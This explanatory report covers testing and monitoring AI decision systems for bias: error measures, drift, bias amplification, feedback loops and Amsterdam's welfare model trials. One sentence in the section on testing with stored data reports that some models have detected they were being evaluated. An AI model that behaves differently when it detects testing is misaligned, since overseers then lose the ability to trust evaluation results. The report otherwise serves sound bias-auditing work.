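# Testing and monitoring AI systems for amplified bias and errors, before and after release

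## What is measured, and at which stages of a system's life

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whose benefit claim to investigate, whom to interview for a job, which patient needs a test and whose face matches a police photograph. Such a system takes data about a person and returns a score, a category or a recommendation, and a member of staff often then acts on it. These systems make mistakes, as do the staff who use them. Testing a system for bias means counting its mistakes, both overall and for each group of people, and comparing the counts with those of the process it replaces. Some of this work happens before release, and the rest has to happen afterwards because populations, data and software keep changing once a system is in use.

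### Errors, gaps between groups, and discrimination

An error is a single output that does not match the facts, such as flagging a valid claim or missing a patient who is ill. Random errors even out over many cases, but bias in the statistical sense does not. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as an effect that systematically distorts a result. A difference in errors between groups exists when the system is wrong more often about one group than about another, by more than chance would explain. Such a difference can arise without anyone intending it, simply because developers trained the system on people unlike those it is later used on.

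Whether a system discriminates unlawfully is a legal question that an error count cannot settle. In the United States, as Schwartz and colleagues summarise the law, unlawful discrimination takes two main forms. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a group with such a trait. Courts judging disparate impact have looked at whether the gap is statistically significant, and in 2022 the federal appeal courts disagreed about whether it must also be large enough to matter in practice. Under disability law, an assessment can also unlawfully "screen out" an individual applicant because of a disability, even where disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else. A system can therefore pass every group comparison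 described below and still break the law.

### Six measures from one table

Suppose an office uses a system to pick benefit claims for investigation. It receives 200 claims, 100 from each of two groups (the figures are invented). Unusually, its investigators check every claim, including those the system did not flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a problem that the system flags | 40 | 12 |
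| Claims with a problem that the system misses | 10 | 8 |
| Claims in order that the system flags | 10 | 12 |
| Claims in order that the system leaves alone | 40 | 68 |
| All claims | 100 | 100 |

Six measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all flags ÷ all claims | 50/100 = 50% | 24/100 = 24% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ claims in order | 10/50 = 20% | 12/80 = 15% |
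| False negative rate | missed problems ÷ claims with a problem | 10/50 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ all claims | 10/100 = 10% | 12/100 = 12% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 10/50 = 20% | 12/24 = 50% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Error measures can disagree about which group a system treats worse. In group A, 50 of 100 claims have problems, against 20 of 100 in group B. A person whose claim is in order has a 20% risk of being investigated in group A and a 15% risk in group B, so group A fares worse by the false positive rate. But the system wrongly flags 12 people in group B and 10 in group A, so group B fares worse by the false positive share. Group B also fares worse by the false discovery rate, since half of its flags are mistaken, a higher proportion than in group A. The measures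 disagree because problem claims are more common in group A and each measure divides the number of wrong flags by a different total, which is the claims in order for the false positive rate, all claims for the false positive share, and all flags for the false discovery rate.

Fairness criteria based on these measures conflict in the same way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) contrasts statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, with equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. A system can rarely satisfy both when the groups differ as they do here. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) warns that different analyses of the same data may reach conflicting conclusions unless someone clearly specifies the criterion.

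The choice should depend on what a flag does to a person. When a flag leads to an investigation, which is a burden, the main harm is being wrongly flagged. When selection brings a job interview or a treatment, the harm is the false negative, a suitable person whom the system passes over. The meaning of the impact ratio also depends on what selection brings. US hiring guidelines, quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, treat a ratio below four-fifths as general evidence of adverse impact on the less-selected group. Group B's 0.48 would fall far below that threshold if the system were choosing people for interviews, but in the invented office the more-selected group carries more of the burden. The ratio also doesn't measure whether any of the selections was correct, and in small groups it can cross a fixed threshold by chance.

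### Labels, baselines and context

Everything in the table depends on how "claims with a problem" are identified. The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a system to predict and testers score it against, and it can differ from what actually happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the actual outcome from the one stored in a database. If investigators are stricter with group A, their strictness affects both the training data and the test data, and the system may look accurate because it has learned to repeat their judgments. NIST's *Measure*, part of a guide to managing AI risks, describes a related problem with qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as "hireability" or a propensity to commit crime. Developers substitute an indicator they can count, such as arrests, which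 reflect where police patrol as well as who offends. The guide says teams should demonstrate that the indicator measures the concept, a property called construct validity. Comparing error rates can't demonstrate this, because every error rate is calculated as if the label were correct.

A baseline is the performance of the process that the system replaces or assists, measured in the same way. Without one, a false positive rate of 20% is hard to interpret. It would be a setback if caseworkers wrongly flagged 8% of valid claims, and an improvement if they wrongly flagged 30%. A baseline also helps reveal bias amplification, which is a wider gap between groups than the old process or the training data contained. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, teams at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation set targets relative to standard practice before they develop a model. Not everyone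 works in this order. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three NIST workshops where participants were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

Testers split results by subgroup because an average can hide poor performance in one group. If a system is wrong about 5% of people in a group of 900 and about 25% in a group of 100, its overall error rate is 7%, which may look acceptable but matches neither group's rate. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, call measuring performance separately for each group "disaggregated evaluation". Most such tests use race, gender or social class, but the method works for any division of people, including combinations such as women over sixty. Each further split leaves fewer people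 in each group, which makes the results less certain.

The same reasoning applies to context, the conditions in which the system works. A scanner in another hospital produces different images. A screening tool that suits one job may fail for the next, and a language model may handle a complaint in English better than the same complaint in another language. Seasons matter too. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of influenza, whose rise and fall changes the share of patients who have the condition a model looks for. The way a system is used also matters, because a wrong score does less damage when it only orders a queue than when it is used to reject people.

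### The stages of testing

Developers first test a system on stored data. They hold back past cases with known outcomes, run the system on them and fill in a table like the one above. The test is inexpensive, affects nobody and can be repeated any number of times, so it is well suited to finding gross errors and large gaps between well-represented subgroups. However, old cases may come from other places or years, and they may have been poorly selected. *DEPLOYR*, an account of software for running models inside hospital record systems, describes samples from which researchers had excluded patients based on facts that emerged only after the moment of prediction, which a live system cannot do. Rao and colleagues point out that systems that generate text are also difficult to test because the same input may produce different outputs on different days, and some models have detected that they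 were being evaluated.

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions do not see its outputs. Some researchers call this shadow mode. It exposes broken data connections and changes in the population since training. Because staff decide as they otherwise would, testers can also compare the system with the baseline on the same cases. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, want testers of medical systems to look beyond accuracy, with questions that include which patients the model would benefit or harm, how long staff need to enter the data, and whether patients are comfortable with its use. A silent trial cannot show what happens once staff see the outputs, which they may trust too much, ignore, or follow more readily for some people than for others.

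A pilot reveals those reactions because its outputs affect real people for a limited time. It also tests whether decisions improve, rather than whether the outputs are right. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on clinical systems, judges AI by its effect on patients, as one would judge a treatment, and notes that randomised trials of that effect are expensive. *DEPLOYR* describes a cheaper design for systems that alert staff only when a score passes a threshold. Researchers compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, who are otherwise much alike, and attribute any jump in outcomes between them to the alert. The result applies only to people near the threshold. A pilot of any design will also miss rare errors, and it provides little evidence about places and seasons it did not include.

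After general release, the system reaches people the pilot left out and is used in ways nobody planned. At this scale, an error that affects one person in ten thousand can show up. So can feedback, in which the system's outputs change people's behaviour and therefore the data it receives next. But someone still has to measure these effects, and release often ends the old process, so the two can no longer be compared live.

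Monitoring is measurement that continues while a system is in use. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in even partial working operation, so monitoring in their sense should already be running during a pilot. Monitoring can detect drift, a change over time in the people, the data or the system that makes earlier results unreliable. It can find a gap between groups only if the organisation records or can estimate who belongs to which group, and it will miss harms that are never recorded.

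Withdrawing a system stops its outputs, but their effects may persist. A wrong flag can stay in a person's file, and a later system may learn from it. An organisation that keeps measuring after withdrawal can see whether errors fall, which is some evidence of what the system contributed, but not how a corrected version would have performed. There is little documentation of practice at this stage, even in medicine. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on systems in use, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

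### Monitoring with known outcomes

When outcomes arrive, monitoring repeats the original test on new cases. Dolin and colleagues set it out as a statistical test. Let *M₀* be the system's score on a chosen measure, such as accuracy, before release, let *M₁* be its score now, and let *τ* be the largest drop that the organisation will tolerate. The alarm sounds when the data give good evidence that

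*M₀ − M₁ > τ*.

A companion test checks whether *M₁* has fallen below a fixed minimum. The two tests can give different results, since a system that was poor from the start may show no decline. Both use averages, so they need to be repeated for each subgroup. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a test that marks each prediction as right or wrong and detects changes in how the errors are distributed. This can reveal a decline among some patients even when the overall score does not change.

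In practice, outcome data are often incomplete, and the gaps follow a pattern. If investigators in the invented office opened only the flagged claims, the office could still calculate the selection rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate. It could no longer calculate the false positive rate or the false negative rate, because it would not know which unflagged claims were in order. The 18 problems that the system missed would go uncounted. Investigating a random sample of unflagged claims would let the office estimate both rates, but it would mean opening some claims that nobody suspects.

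### Monitoring without known outcomes

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful for monitoring. A borrower may default months after the loan, and a bank may confirm a fraud only when a customer disputes the payment. Engineers then monitor the system's inputs and outputs for drift. Leest and colleagues report that such signals correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of methods, likewise notes that a detected shift may leave overall performance unchanged. The opposite failure, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous. If a new medical guideline changes which patients count as ill, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which researchers call concept drift. The inputs look the same as before, so monitoring them cannot reveal the change.

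A more ambitious approach estimates the error rate itself, and for this the cause of a shift in the data is critical. If many more claimants suddenly appear to have no income, they may have lost their jobs, or the link to the payroll register may have failed. The data look the same in both cases, but the claimants' circumstances differ.

Leest and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. They tried two existing estimation methods. Importance weighting uses old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones, so it assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and carries the old outcomes over, which assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed. They compared each estimate with the model's true F1 score, a figure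 between 0 and 1 that combines the share of actual cancellations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault sets half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

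Each method worked when its assumption held, but did worse than using no method when that assumption failed. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either method. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults in the data pipeline and reproducing them on old cases with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates, but it covers only faults the pipeline is equipped to detect.

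Other methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model is on average 90% sure of its answers, its estimated accuracy is 90%. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the confidence scores using cases with known outcomes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a single adjustment for all categories can still mislead, because models are often too sure of common categories and not sure enough of rare ones. Their tool adjusts each category separately and reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents an alarm that is based on disagreement between models and designed to ignore harmless shifts. Its statistical guarantees also hold only under certain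 assumptions.

An organisation that monitors by estimate must keep checking some cases by hand, because only real outcomes can show whether such assumptions still hold. Dolin and colleagues suggest sending reviewers first to the cases the model is least certain about, since those often lie where it performs worst. A random sample is still the simpler way to estimate an error rate across a whole group, because a sample of hard cases will make the system look worse than it is.

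## How an AI system can enlarge a bias

Error rates can show a gap between groups, but not whether the system copied that gap from earlier decisions or widened it. Suppose caseworkers in the invented office used to flag 40% of claims from group A and 30% from group B, and developers trained the system on those decisions. If the system also flags 40% and 30%, it reproduces the caseworkers' gap of ten percentage points, whether or not that gap was fair. The system described earlier flagged 50% and 24%, so it would have widened the gap to 26 points. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) uses the same test. Under that test, a model that predicts something at different rates for men and women amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the rates in its training data.

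Testers therefore need to measure at least two gaps, one in the training data or the old process and one in the system's outputs. Both measurements should cover the same kind of cases, or a real change in the claims could be mistaken for amplification. The choice of reference can also decide the result. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, argue that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, measured how strongly a language model linked occupations to the pronouns "he" and "she". The model amplified bias by 0.137 compared with an even split in every occupation, but the same outputs scored −0.125, a reduction, compared with US employment statistics.

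### Inside the model

The term comes from an experiment on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained models to label two large collections, imSitu, where the labels name an activity and who is doing it, and MS-COCO, where they name objects. For each label *o* and gender *g* they counted how often the two occurred together, *c(o, g)*, and calculated a bias score:

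*b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]*

A score above one half means the label leans towards that gender. Zhao and colleagues calculated the score for the training labels (*b₀*) and for the model's predictions on new photographs (*b₁*). Mean amplification is the average of *b₁ − b₀* over all labels, where each label's scores are for the gender it leaned towards in training.

In imSitu's training photographs, 33% of the people cooking were men. In the model's predictions, only 16% were, so the score linking women to cooking rose from 0.67 to 0.84. The mean amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities in imSitu and 0.036 across 66 objects in MS-COCO. Bias grew more than average for labels that were already heavily skewed towards one gender.

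Training a model only for accuracy can enlarge a bias. When a photograph of a cook is too unclear to show the person's gender, "woman" is the right guess about two times in three, so a model makes the fewest mistakes by always guessing "woman". It then labels all the cooks in unclear photographs as women, though only about two-thirds of them are. Zhao and colleagues reduced this amplification by 40% to 48% on test photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy, by forcing the gender ratio for each label to stay close to its training ratio.

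Wang and Russakovsky later showed that the formula could record an increase in bias as a reduction. Men make up about 71% of the people in the MS-COCO collection but appear in only 56% of its photographs that contain an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The formula treated ovens as associated with men because 56% is a majority. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the formula recorded a 0.10 reduction in bias.

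The formula also combined two different errors. Men's share of the keyboard photographs rose from 70% in the training labels to 83% in the predictions. This increase could have come from detecting keyboards too often in photographs of men, or from labelling people near keyboards as men too often. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two errors and found that the model detected too few keyboards in photographs of men but too often labelled people near keyboards as men. The fault was in how the model recognised gender, so adjusting its keyboard detection would not have corrected it.

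Their corrected measure therefore has two versions, one for each direction. For a system that makes decisions about people, the relevant version measures whether membership of a group changes the predicted outcome. For each group *A* and outcome *T*, it takes the difference

*Δ = P(predicted T | A) − P(actual T | A)*.

Each difference keeps its sign if *A* and *T* occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance (*P(A and T) > P(A) × P(T)*), and otherwise its sign is reversed. The measure is the average over all pairs. Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a collection are painting, and a model predicts 85% and 20%. The differences are +0.10 for women and −0.05 for men. Painting is less common among men, so the second difference becomes +0.05, and the amplification is the average, 0.075. Researchers have since proposed further variants. *A Woman with a Knife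 or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) points out that one of them, which handles several traits at once, cannot distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease.

Testers can make all these comparisons before release, using the stored training labels and predictions. They still need to check how much the result depends on the model's settings and on chance. The MS-COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved its decision threshold until the two shares matched, amplification by the original formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Retraining the same model from a different random start can also change the result while leaving accuracy almost the same, so Wang and Russakovsky recommend several training runs and a confidence interval. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without a confidence interval.

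A score near zero offers little reassurance when the labels are biased. Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but the false positive rates for two racial groups differed widely at every realistic threshold. Labels for such tools usually come from arrest records, which are an imperfect indicator of crime, as discussed earlier.

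### Through the records used for retraining

A system can also change the data that its next version learns from. Its outputs determine where staff look, and staff record what they find there. Developers add those records to the training data, and the next version sends staff back to the same places. Nobody records what staff would have found elsewhere. This feedback loop can widen a gap even when every record is correct.

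*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day a police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The officer discovers crime at its true rate, which is a generous assumption.

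In a simplified example of the mechanism, 10% of patrols in area A find crime, compared with 11% in area B. The department makes 1,000 patrols a month. It splits them evenly between the areas in the first month, then divides them each month in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. The figures are averages and leave out random variation.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
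|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The split in month 2 is correct, since area B has 52.4% of the crime. But B's records for that month reflect both its higher crime rate and its extra patrols, and the department treats the whole difference as a difference in crime. The error then compounds every month. In the original urn, old records stay in the data, so the shift is slower, but Ensign and colleagues proved that with rates of 10% and 11%, area B still eventually receives all the patrols. If the two rates are equal, the patrols don't settle into an equal split, and the final split depends on the starting records and on chance.

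Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of drug use. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but the model moved towards sending 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. They propose discarding discovered crimes more often in heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought the split of patrols close to the true crime rates. The method may fail in a real city, where neither reports nor discoveries follow the true rate of crime. The researchers did not observe a police force using it.

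Testing on stored records can't expose such a loop. By month 51 almost every new record comes from area B, so a model that predicts crime only in B will look very accurate. To detect the problem, an organisation has to log where each version of the system sent staff, compare the versions over time and collect some data the system did not influence, such as records from visits chosen at random. Hiring and lending have the same difficulty, because an employer learns only how its own hires perform and a bank learns only whether its borrowers repay.

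Language models now face a version of this loop because some of the text used to train them was written by earlier models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model on 27,752 short, human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, each continuing the opening words of a real one, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round, they used unseen human-written biographies to test whether the model identified men's and women's professions equally well. The score for the gap between men and women rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while the model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, fell from 16.07 to 10.55.

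That improvement is not very surprising, because Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's training text, which the model had largely written itself. The first round is better evidence of an early, hidden change, because the gap had already reached 15.84 while the score on a general knowledge test had barely moved. By the fifth round that score had dropped by about a quarter, which an ordinary quality check would have caught. Results also depended on the method. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round, then fell almost to its starting level as the model got worse overall. Restarting each round from the model trained on human text lowered the highest gap in the main experiment from 20.37 to 18.34. These results come from one small model and one kind of bias, but they are a reason to repeat subgroup tests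 after every retraining, on data that no model has written.

Models can also favour machine-written text without retraining. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same language model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés. An employer that trained its next screening tool on those shortlists would pass the preference on to the new tool.

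### Through the people who use it

Staff who see a system's outputs may take on its bias, even on cases they judge before seeing its answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

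They traced the increase to noise in the training answers. When they trained the network on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", its tilt was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every set "more sad". The tilt was the only pattern left to learn, which is the same mechanism as in the unclear photographs of cooks.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their minds. The share of "more sad" among their *first* answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 49.9% before this stage to an average of 56.3% during it, a large effect (*d* = 0.84, where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations). When the advice came from other people instead, first answers did not change significantly. The label explained part of this difference,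 since people who received the network's answers but believed they came from a person also shifted towards "more sad", but less.

The effect took time to develop. Participants chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time over the first 50 sets and 61.4% over the last 50. A short pilot or a silent trial of any length would have missed it. Glickman and Sharot did not establish whether the bias persists after people stop using the system.

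A similar shift occurred in an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator that produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. The experiment had 100 participants. Those who viewed these pictures picked a white man as the probable financial manager in 38.2% of choices, up from 32.4% before viewing them. A comparison group who viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase (*d* = 0.46 for the difference between the groups).

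Hiring is closer to the decisions that public bodies and companies make. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), analysed 1,526 tasks in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were qualified, with résumés of similar quality; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded tasks in which participants chose that person. In the remaining tasks, participants therefore chose two applicants from one group and one from the other. They worked first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The researchers based the moderate level of bias in these recommendations on the preferences of three real language models. The results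 for the high-status jobs were as follows.

| AI advice | Advice favouring white applicants | Participants' choices favouring white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

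People reviewing the AI's recommendations passed on moderate bias almost unchanged and reduced severe bias only slightly. The system created a large gap in their choices, where there had been almost none without AI. When the AI was severely biased against white applicants, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor changed their choices. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a "human in the loop", a person who reviews each recommendation, do not address this influence.

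The setting was artificial. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, all the applicants had men's names, and the participants were paid online volunteers, few of whom can have had much at stake. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), senior researcher Aylin Caliskan says that real hiring data is almost impossible to get. An employer could run the same comparison on its own staff, giving some of them no advice. Stored data would show which applicants the tool favors, but not how closely recruiters follow its advice. The bias matters more when many employers buy the same tool, because an applicant may then meet the same preference at each of them.

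Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, before screening applicants. They chose applicants who did not fit the racial stereotype for a job about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the result merits further research but is too weak to justify relying on such tests as a safeguard.

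The same influence can improve human decisions if the advice is good. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points (*d* = 0.32). Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points (*d* = 0.28). Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong. This suggests that asking staff whether a tool influences them is an unreliable way to find out.

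There is also some evidence from real hiring. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. The software did the screening itself, so the result does not show that recruiters become fairer when they receive its advice. A system's effect also depends heavily on the people it replaces or assists. Pisanelli's recruiters had a large gender gap that software could narrow, whereas the University of Washington's participants chose almost evenly on their own, so advice could do little to make them fairer. An organisation can learn which situation it is in only by first measuring bias in its own staff's decisions, as Amsterdam did when it compared a welfare model with its caseworkers.

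## Amsterdam's welfare model, tested in stages before release

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tried it first on stored cases, then on recent applications with no consequences for the applicants, and finally in a live pilot in 2023. Few public bodies test this much; Rotterdam, for example, had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. For that article, journalists obtained Smart Check's code through a public records request and had the city run their tests on its data.

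In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check would replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people, be right more often about those it flagged and treat groups more equally. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error may have to pay them back.

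### Training on past investigations

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate effect for each piece of information and adds the effects together, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, dropped age after a council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected, and tried to avoid stand-ins for these traits, such as postcodes. They knew that the remaining features could still be correlated with them. The model labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if its score was above 0.56.

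The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives an example of how skewed caseworkers' judgments can be. When staff at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, chose students for home visits by hand, they picked those with a non-European migration background six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin. All of Smart Check's error rates depend on such judgments, because the city could only measure errors against its own investigators' conclusions.

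The stored cases also differed from ordinary applicants. More than 50% of them were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Staff had usually investigated the people in the stored cases for a reason, but the model would screen everyone, which can greatly change the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose a model catches half of the applications with a problem and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications have a problem, it makes 250 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so 38% of its flags are wrong. If only 70 have a problem, it makes 35 correct flags and 279 wrong ones, so 89% are wrong, even though its error rates are the same.

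### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, as it was before the city tried to correct it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those measures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
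| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Applications worth investigating (derived) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| False negative rate (derived) | 55.6% | 40.8% |

Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these figures. They most probably come from the stored training and test cases, because the derived shares of applications worth investigating are close to the 50% or more in the training data and far above what caseworkers flagged in practice. They may instead come from the later trial on recent applications, because the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants is 1.29 times that for Dutch applicants, close to the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for that trial.

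The measures gave conflicting results, as they did for the invented office. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the selection rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate.

Two identities explain why a developer cannot make all these measures equal. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating. Then

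*false positive share = selection rate × false discovery rate*

*false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate*

The second identity holds because only applications that are in order, a share of 1 − *p*, can be wrongly flagged. If two groups have the same false positive share but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags.

The published figures show the size of the conflict. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.70%, their false positive rate would have been 34.0% (13.70 ÷ 40.3, because only 40.3% of their applications were in order), against 25.9% for Dutch applicants. If it had also flagged 34.58% of each group, the false discovery rates would have matched too, at 39.60%, but the model would have caught 44% of the Dutch applications worth investigating and only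 35% of the non-Dutch ones. Equalising the false positive rates instead would have meant wrongly flagging 10.4% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants.

The same arithmetic lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica's investigation, which *How to evaluate automated decision systems* credits with bringing the subject to public prominence, found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

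The identities rule out full equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. They don't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger conclusion that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A model that made no mistakes on these cases would have no gap in any of the error measures, and its selection rates would differ by 12.7 percentage points (59.7 minus 47.0) instead of 18.5. The trade-off becomes unavoidable when developers can't make the model more accurate and can only move its errors from one group to another.

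The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and that groups should carry this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also practical, because staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. But as the example above shows, an honest non-Dutch applicant could still face a higher risk of investigation than an honest Dutch applicant after the city had met its target.

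### A trial without consequences

The city next ran the model on applications residents had made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged to check whether the flags were right, and their findings had no effect on the applicants. This was something between a test on stored data and a silent trial. The applications were recent and came from the population the model would later screen, but the city scored them retrospectively, so it could not test how the model would work in daily use.

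In testing, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center also reports that it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city had also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. By comparing the two, the city could see that the model had introduced a different bias rather than copying its staff's, and that, overall, vulnerable groups fared worse under the model than under the existing process.

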